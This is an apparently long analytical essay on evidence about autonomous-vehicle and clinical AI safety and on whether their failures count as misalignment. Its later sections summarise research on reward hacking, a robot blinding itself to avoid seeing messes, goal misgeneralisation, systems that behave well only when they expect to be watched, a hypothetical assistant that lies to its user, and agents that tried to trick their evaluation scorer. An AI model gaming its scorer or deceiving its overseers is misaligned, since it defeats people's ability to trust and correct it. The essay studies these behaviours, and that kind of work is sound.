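Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the description of each crash reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of 736 crashes.

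Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. For all crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

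The human crash rates that IIHS used provide a check on Waymo's benchmark. The last column excludes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes because the IIHS figures have no such correction.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
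| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The two sources nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of more than three in San Francisco. This is probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since those streets are more dangerous for everyone. But against the IIHS rate, with the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64% lower than that of human drivers, compared with the 90% that Waymo reports. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that the weaker IIHS result for San Francisco may also reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

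Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on whether anybody called the police. According to Waymo, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from newer cars.

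None of these studies is fully independent. IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage data and the operators' own crash descriptions, and Swiss Re worked with Waymo. Still, the three methods have different weaknesses, and all find a large reduction.

Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates. This requires no mileage data, so the study could include other operators, although about four-fifths of the driverless crashes were still Waymo's. In rear-end crashes serious enough for the comparison, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The method cannot show that automated cars crash less often overall. Human data were available only to 2024, so the comparison excluded about two-thirds of the recorded automated vehicle crashes.

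### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive with no one inside who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang estimated that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison is the better answer because it shows an 82% reduction and doesn't depend on whether the car has passengers.

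Critics also point out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so researchers cannot tell how much of Waymo's lower injury rate comes from driving on slower roads. The published comparison also excludes freeways, so it does not cover the kind of driving that led to the 2026 recall over closed work zones.

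Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a service "safe", but they defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. It is the right benchmark for predicting what happens when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary driver. A regulator setting a standard for new cars could reasonably ask for a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

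Pooling all of Waymo's miles also hides differences in crash rates between software versions. If a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 5 million miles before the company withdrew it, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet has to drive a long way before their absence means anything. If human drivers have λ deaths per mile and a fleet is exactly as dangerous, the chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is

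P(no deaths) = e^(−λ*N*)

To reject that possibility with 95% confidence, the chance must be no more than 0.05. This requires λ*N* ≥ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or

*N* ≥ 3 / λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than US drivers. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles.

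Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the first threshold, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them. The struck car then bumped an empty Waymo car in the line. A report later rated Waymo's cars as more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers, and Miller objected in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026) that this crash made up a third of the report's statistical case. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

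Leaving out such crashes is fair only if researchers also leave out crashes in which human drivers were hit while waiting at a light. If researchers count these crashes, the fleet needs more miles. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, which gives about 430 million miles at the 2025 rate. With two deaths, it becomes 6.3, which gives about 570 million.

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's roads, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS data contain 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower than that, a fleet would need to drive only 136 million miles without being involved in a fatal crash. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. Its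 low rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the data on deaths are not yet enough to prove it.

### Why medical errors leave less trace

A crash has a time and a place, usually damages something, and often leaves a police report and sensor recordings. A missed diagnosis is harder to recognize because it may look like an illness that got worse. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, nobody on the ward may think of the software when the patient deteriorates. A patient whose cancer was missed on a scan may find out two years later at another hospital. To establish whether the software was at fault, somebody would have to reopen the old scan, run the same version of the software on it, and decide whether a good radiologist would have noticed the cancer at the time.

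Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, writes that ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, expanded its confidential Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 and asked hospitals to report AI errors and near misses. ECRI had surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether errors had occurred. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

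These are shares of managers, not of AI outputs. A hospital that checks its software carefully will find more errors than one that does not, so its record may look worse. ECRI's network can bring together reports of similar faults that individual hospitals would dismiss as isolated events, but it cannot produce an error rate unless hospitals also report how often they use each tool.

FDA's adverse event database, MAUDE, has the same weakness. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. FDA warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified and that nobody can calculate a rate from them. The form works for a pump that stops or a battery that catches fire, but works much less well for an algorithm that misses more cancers on dark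 skin, because no single patient's case shows that pattern. The system excludes software that the law does not count as a device.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are better documented. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with little or no clinical validation (testing of how well a device works on patients). Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which often requires no new clinical study.

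The early recalls suggest that hospitals and manufacturers soon found faults that tests on patients might have caught before sale. The recall rate of 6% (60 of 950 devices) doesn't measure the share of AI devices that are faulty, because a device with few users may have a fault that nobody has noticed, and a company that monitors its products well may issue more recalls than a careless one. The study found that publicly traded companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the recalls. These companies may be under pressure to launch early, as the researchers suggested, or they may sell to more hospitals.

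### A screening trial with good results

Records of failures leave out the patients whom AI helped, so they cannot show whether a tool does more good than harm. Randomised trials can, and one of the largest, the Swedish MASAI trial, supports the use of AI in breast screening. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

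The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include cancers that screening missed, so the trial measured errors that ordinary records tend to leave out. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
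| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was below the 20% increase the researchers had set in advance as their limit, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse by that standard, but it did not show that AI-supported reading prevented interval cancers.

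Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial used one AI product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Even so, it is much stronger evidence about patients than an AUC calculated from old images, because it tested the software and the radiologists working together. The Penda study in Nairobi had the same advantage.

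### Safer on average and still wrong

A system can be safer than people on average and still have a specification error. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet has 18. If a wrong rule about school buses causes one more, the fleet has 19, and its crash rate is still 81% lower than the human drivers'. The average hardly changes, but the rule will keep putting children at risk until somebody corrects it. Equally, finding the wrong rule does not show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

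Each kind of evidence therefore suits a different question.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can this kind of failure happen? | A single well-documented incident |
| Why did it happen? | An investigation with access to logs, code and training data |
| How often does it happen? | A count of failures together with a count of the occasions on which they could have happened |
| Does the system hurt fewer people than the drivers it replaces? | Crash rates on similar roads, with the same definition of a crash |
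| Are patients better off when doctors use the tool? | A randomised trial that measures patients' outcomes |
| Does it fail particular people or situations? | Separate results for each group or situation, with enough cases in each |

Waymo's crash record is good evidence on the fourth question, but it cannot settle whether the cars handle school buses properly.

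## Do these failures count as misalignment?

A rule that sends cars past stopped school buses is a fault even in a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers do. Some researchers would also call it misalignment, the word they use for the danger that a far more capable AI system might pursue something nobody wanted. If the word fits both, roads and hospitals already provide evidence about that danger. The argument has three premises:

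1. The systems did things that people did not want.
2. The cause lay in the objective, the target or the training, and not in broken parts.
3. The same causes act on more capable, goal-directed systems.

If all three premises hold, the failures are evidence about misalignment in those systems. People dispute each premise and disagree about what "misalignment" means.

### What people mean by the word

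*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three concepts of alignment. Under "task reliability", a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The worry in this third case is about future systems too capable for people to control.

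The original Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, so it was misaligned in the sense of task reliability. The care programme's cost algorithm was misaligned in the sense of social judiciousness, because it turned unequal access to ordinary care into unequal access to extra help. Neither system could have taken control of anything. Jha and colleagues add that these concepts can conflict. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts protects people from its incompetence, but could also make a system with bad aims more effective.

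The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment broadly as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Almost every failure of self-driving cars and clinical AI fits this definition if the system would repeat it.

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a much narrower definition of alignment. An AI system is aligned with a person, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose an assistant buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges, believing that the employer likes apples. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful, but no more aligned. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he described a stereotypical bad case in which the AI system wants there to be many paperclips in the long run, while humanity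 wants to flourish.

Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knows how to identify a machine's motives. The training objective does not settle what they are, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness but few people make that their aim. He also noted that the definition is hard to apply to systems with very low capabilities, which include most of the clinical models. A formula that multiplies blood pressure by a weight is not trying to do what the hospital wants or to act against it. Waymo's planner is a harder case, because one could say it was trying to clear the road for the bus. But as far as anyone outside Waymo knows, it had no representation of its designers' wishes that it could try to satisfy.

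Under a definition between these two, a system is misaligned if it is in effect optimised to do the wrong thing, whether or not it has motives. Wrong targets and wrong rules then count as misalignment, but a camera's failure to detect a pedestrian in fog does not. This definition seems the most useful for these cases because it separates failures that need different repairs.

### Did people want something else?

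Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a bad outcome alone doesn't show that a system is misaligned, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Intentions are also easy to reconstruct afterwards, so people can describe almost any harm as "unintended".

Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2000. The system would have done just what people wanted at the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judged only by consequences would have to call that system misaligned in retrospect. He recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

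Most of the cases pass this stricter test. Passing a stopped school bus was already illegal, whether or not it hurt anybody, when Waymo's cars did it. The hospital had set up its care programme for patients with complex needs before researchers found that the algorithm was overlooking many of them. Uber had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The dragging in San Francisco is less clear, but Exponent's judgement that an alert human driver would have stopped to investigate doesn't depend on how badly the woman was hurt.

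A harder problem is that people wanted different things from these systems, so anyone who calls one misaligned has to say whose wishes it went against. Tesla's rolling stops suited the company and the customers who turned them on, but broke the law. The buyers of the cost algorithm did want to control spending.

### Did the cause lie in the software or in the organisation?

Raji and Dobbe examined how well the categories of Amodei and colleagues explained real failures. They treated the crashes in Tempe and Williston as failures of "safe exploration", avoiding harm while a system is still learning. In their view, both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public, so technical failures were to be expected and the lack of adequate safety measures mattered more.

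Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber could check on its operators in Tempe but rarely did, whereas a theorist might say there was no plan for an absent supervisor. In Williston, the driver could override Autopilot at any time, which meets a technical requirement called safe interruptibility, but he had come to rely on the system and did nothing. Their third case is IBM's cancer adviser in Houston, which had no patient records to learn from. They contrast it with IBM's genomics project, which used structured and consistently recorded genetic data and which they considered the most successful Watson launch up to that time.

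They conclude from these cases that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction, and more often blame a network of poor interactions with users and others. They want safety researchers to study mistakes in everyday engineering, test their theories against real cases, and consult the people a system affects as well as its designers.

They give Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, but the NTSB put the operator's inattention first. This barely weakens their argument, since operator inattention isn't a software fault either.

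Organisational and technical explanations can both be true of the same crash. Uber's weak safety management helps explain why nobody corrected software that assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and that flaw helps explain how the weak management led to a death. A better-run company would still have had to change the software, as Uber eventually did. The evidence for a technical cause is even stronger in the care programme, because a new training label changed which patients the model selected without any change in safety culture.

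Few of the cases are this clear. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* against attributing a failure "automatically to the objective". A trained system may not maximise the quantity its designers trained it on, so investigators have to work out whether each failure came from the specification, the learning, the execution or some combination of these.

Nor does every imperfect objective do harm. Let *H* be the value people place on each possible choice and *S* the value the objective gives it. If

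*S* = *aH* + *b*, with *a* > 0

for every choice, then *S* and *H* rank all the choices in the same order, and a system that maximises *S* does just what people want. An objective is at fault in a way that matters only if maximising it can select something unacceptable.

By that standard, there is strong evidence that the objective was at fault in the cost algorithm, where there was an experiment, and in Tesla's rolling stops, which were deliberate. The evidence is fairly good for the school bus violations of autumn 2025, which Waymo traced to a rule. It is weak for the telephone pole, because Waymo did not explain why the pole had a low damage score.

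The premise's phrase "not in broken parts" also covers failures that some people would not call misalignment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) contrasts misalignment with "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended although its goals have not gone wrong. This category includes reliability problems in general, and the paper's example is odd strings of text that caused strange answers from GPT-2 and GPT-3. By this division, the algorithms that missed skin cancers on dark skin malfunctioned, although they had no broken parts.

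### Do the same causes act on more capable systems?

Amodei and colleagues treated accidents in present and future systems as one subject. They argued that accidents happen in almost every branch of engineering, and that bringing in superintelligence can make the discussion needlessly speculative. They expected learning by trial and error from rewards, more complex surroundings, and greater autonomy to make the problems worse. Some failures require skill. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its vision so that it finds none, but it first has to discover that this works.

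Whether the mistakes in these cases will disappear as AI improves depends on their cause. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores those results. Better predictions lead to fewer clumsy mistakes, but they also help the system reach the wrong result more efficiently if the scoring is wrong.

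In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty reward functions for simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents of different sizes on these functions and measured how well each agent did on the true objective. For five of the nine, larger agents did worse on that objective, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

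In one traffic simulation, the true objective was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small agents merged a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast, but the stopped car made no progress.

The other four faulty rewards caused no such drop. In the video game, for example, an agent rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points as it grew, because surviving longer earned points. Pan and colleagues designed the faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, but the experiments show that greater skill can make the results of a wrong objective worse.

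A small error in the objective might seem to guarantee a small loss. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that it does under one condition. Suppose *S* and *H* differ by at most *ε* for every available plan. The system picks the plan *s* with the highest *S*, while *h* is the plan people would value most. Then

*H*(*h*) ≤ *S*(*h*) + *ε* ≤ *S*(*s*) + *ε* ≤ *H*(*s*) + 2*ε*

so the system's choice is worse than the best plan by at most 2*ε*. The condition has to hold for every plan, though, and designers can check only the plans they have thought of or observed. Average speed was a reasonable measure of good traffic until an agent found that it could park on the ramp.

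A system may learn the wrong goal even when its objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines and demonstrates this failure, in which a system receives correct feedback throughout training but learns a goal that only happens to match that feedback during training. In new conditions, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In one of their examples, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a companion that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers paired it with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed. It steered skilfully around obstacles but collected penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to change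 course. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

Shah and colleagues distinguish what designers want, the objective they build into the system, and the objective that best describes its behaviour. The cost algorithm's behaviour matched the objective its designers gave it, but that objective was not what the hospital wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the built-in objective is right but the system's behaviour fits a different one.

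None of the cases is a clear example of goal misgeneralisation. The nearest are models that learned a misleading cue, such as the melanoma classifier that reacted to surgical ink. The definition requires a system to do some other task well, although the system doesn't have to want anything. The classifier flagged only about half of the harmless moles marked with ink, so it was not a competent ink detector. The COVID-19 detectors lost accuracy in new hospitals without becoming good at anything else that mattered there. Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

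### Would a more capable system have done better?

We can test the third premise on each case by imagining a more capable system with the same specification. If that system would have avoided the harm, the failure was mostly due to a lack of competence, and progress in AI may remove it. If the system would have done the same thing or worse, the fault could carry over to more capable systems.

| Case | Would a more capable system have done better? | Fault that would remain |
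|---|---|---|
| Care programme that predicted cost | No | Cost in place of illness |
| Pneumonia model with the asthma rule | No | Risk under usual care in place of risk at home |
| Tesla's rolling stops | No | Permission to break the law |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Mostly no | Priority for clearing the bus's way |
| Original Epic sepsis model | Mixed | A label that leaves out unrecognised sepsis |
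| Tempe | Mixed | Delayed braking, and no hard braking to soften a crash |
| Dragging in San Francisco | Mixed | No safe response to losing track of a person |
| Waymo in freeway work zones | Probably yes | Perhaps too much weight on other hazards |
| Skin cancer on dark skin | Probably yes | Perhaps mistaken labels |
| Towed pickup in Phoenix | Yes | None known |
| Pneumonia model that used hospital differences | Unclear | Training data that reward the wrong cue |
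| Autopilot with inattentive drivers | Unclear | Reliance on the driver to catch errors |

Better prediction or perception would not have prevented most of these failures. A perfect predictor of cost would still rank Black patients below equally ill White patients, and a perfect predictor of death under usual care would still give asthma patients a low risk. Better cameras would have made Tesla's rolling stops safer, but the cars would still have rolled through stop signs. A Waymo car that judged more accurately that it was blocking a school bus would still have moved out of the way. However, some of the Waymo cars stopped too late, which looks more like poor recognition.

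A more capable sepsis model would have done better on the kinds of case that doctors usually recognise and bill for, but little better on those they miss. It might also have made more use of antibiotic orders, and so scored higher on the usual accuracy measures without warning anyone sooner.

The Tempe crash is a mixed case. Better recognition would probably have saved the woman, but the system would still have followed the same emergency rules the next time a person appeared with less warning. In San Francisco, better tracking could have located the impact correctly, but Cruise's design would still have had no safe response for a car that lost track of a person it had just hit.

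Waymo suggested two reasons why its cars entered work zones, and better perception would remove only one of them, the failure to recognise the zones. If Waymo's software had correctly predicted where the towed pickup would go, the planner would have had no reason to hit it. The skin cancer algorithms had a sensible target, and further training on more varied images closed the gap between skin tones for two of them. That makes "probably yes" a reasonable answer, but it also shows a weakness in the test, because the improvement came from new data and it is debatable whether a system with new data still has the same specification.

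"More capable" is ambiguous too. A pneumonia model that fit its training images better would have relied more on the differences between hospitals, because these predicted the answer in those images, while one that coped better with unfamiliar hospitals would have relied on them less. Drivers might have cancelled out any improvement in Autopilot by watching the road less. A system good enough to need no driver would avoid this, but one that was only somewhat better might not.

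A deeper objection to the "no" verdicts is that a very capable system might understand what its designers meant and tell them that their specification was wrong. A good language model today, if asked to choose patients for extra nursing by predicted cost, might well point out that cost is a poor guide to illness. Christiano calls this kind of assistant aligned. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. The agent among the coloured spheres kept following despite the evidence of its own penalties. Whether a system uses what it knows to correct its instructions depends on its training, which can also go wrong.

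### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

More capable systems might instead fail erratically, with no consistent goal behind their mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 units. One model always recommends 14. Another recommends 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

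They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

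RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one, since a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In the discussion below the post, members of the research team accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, but they defended the main finding about longer tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that even this finding may be due to the questions used, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one.

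The measure is of little use for most of the clinical models. A fixed formula gives the same patient the same score every time, so its variance is always zero, but that doesn't mean it is consistently pursuing a goal.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, because each had a clear right answer. Where the objective is wrong, as it was in the care programme, they worry that the second gap would account for most of the error as models improve and other errors shrink. The paper therefore counts against the view that future failures will come from capable systems coherently pursuing goals they picked up by accident, but it supports the concern that wrong objectives will matter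 more as systems improve.

### What the cases lack

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that some misalignment in AI agents would be unsurprising. An argument that they will disempower humanity needs a much stronger claim, such as that agents will see far less wrong with some kinds of human disempowerment than they should. The cost algorithm gave too little weight to some patients' illness, but it had no plans and no way to gain power, so it offers no evidence for that stronger claim.

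The cases also lack the features that would make misalignment hard to find and fix. Ngo and colleagues use "situational awareness" to mean a system's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including what its supervisors want and whether it is in training. A system with that ability could behave well whenever it expected misbehavior to be caught. Several clinical models did better in testing than in use because of their labels, cues and patients, and none had detected that it was being tested.

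Nobody has reported deception by any of these systems either, though companies sometimes hid information, as Cruise did after the dragging. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary scheduling assistant that does deceive its user. It learned before the pandemic to book restaurant meetings, and when its user asks for a video call instead, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID-19. The sepsis model that raised too many alerts in April 2020 also met conditions it had not been trained for, but it did not try to persuade anyone to keep it running.

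None of the systems resisted correction either. Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts, and Waymo replaced the software in thousands of cars within weeks. Some repairs failed because engineers had not found every cause, a common problem with complicated machines. By contrast, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, about OpenAI agents that tried to learn how their evaluation was scored and worked for days on ways to trick the scorer.
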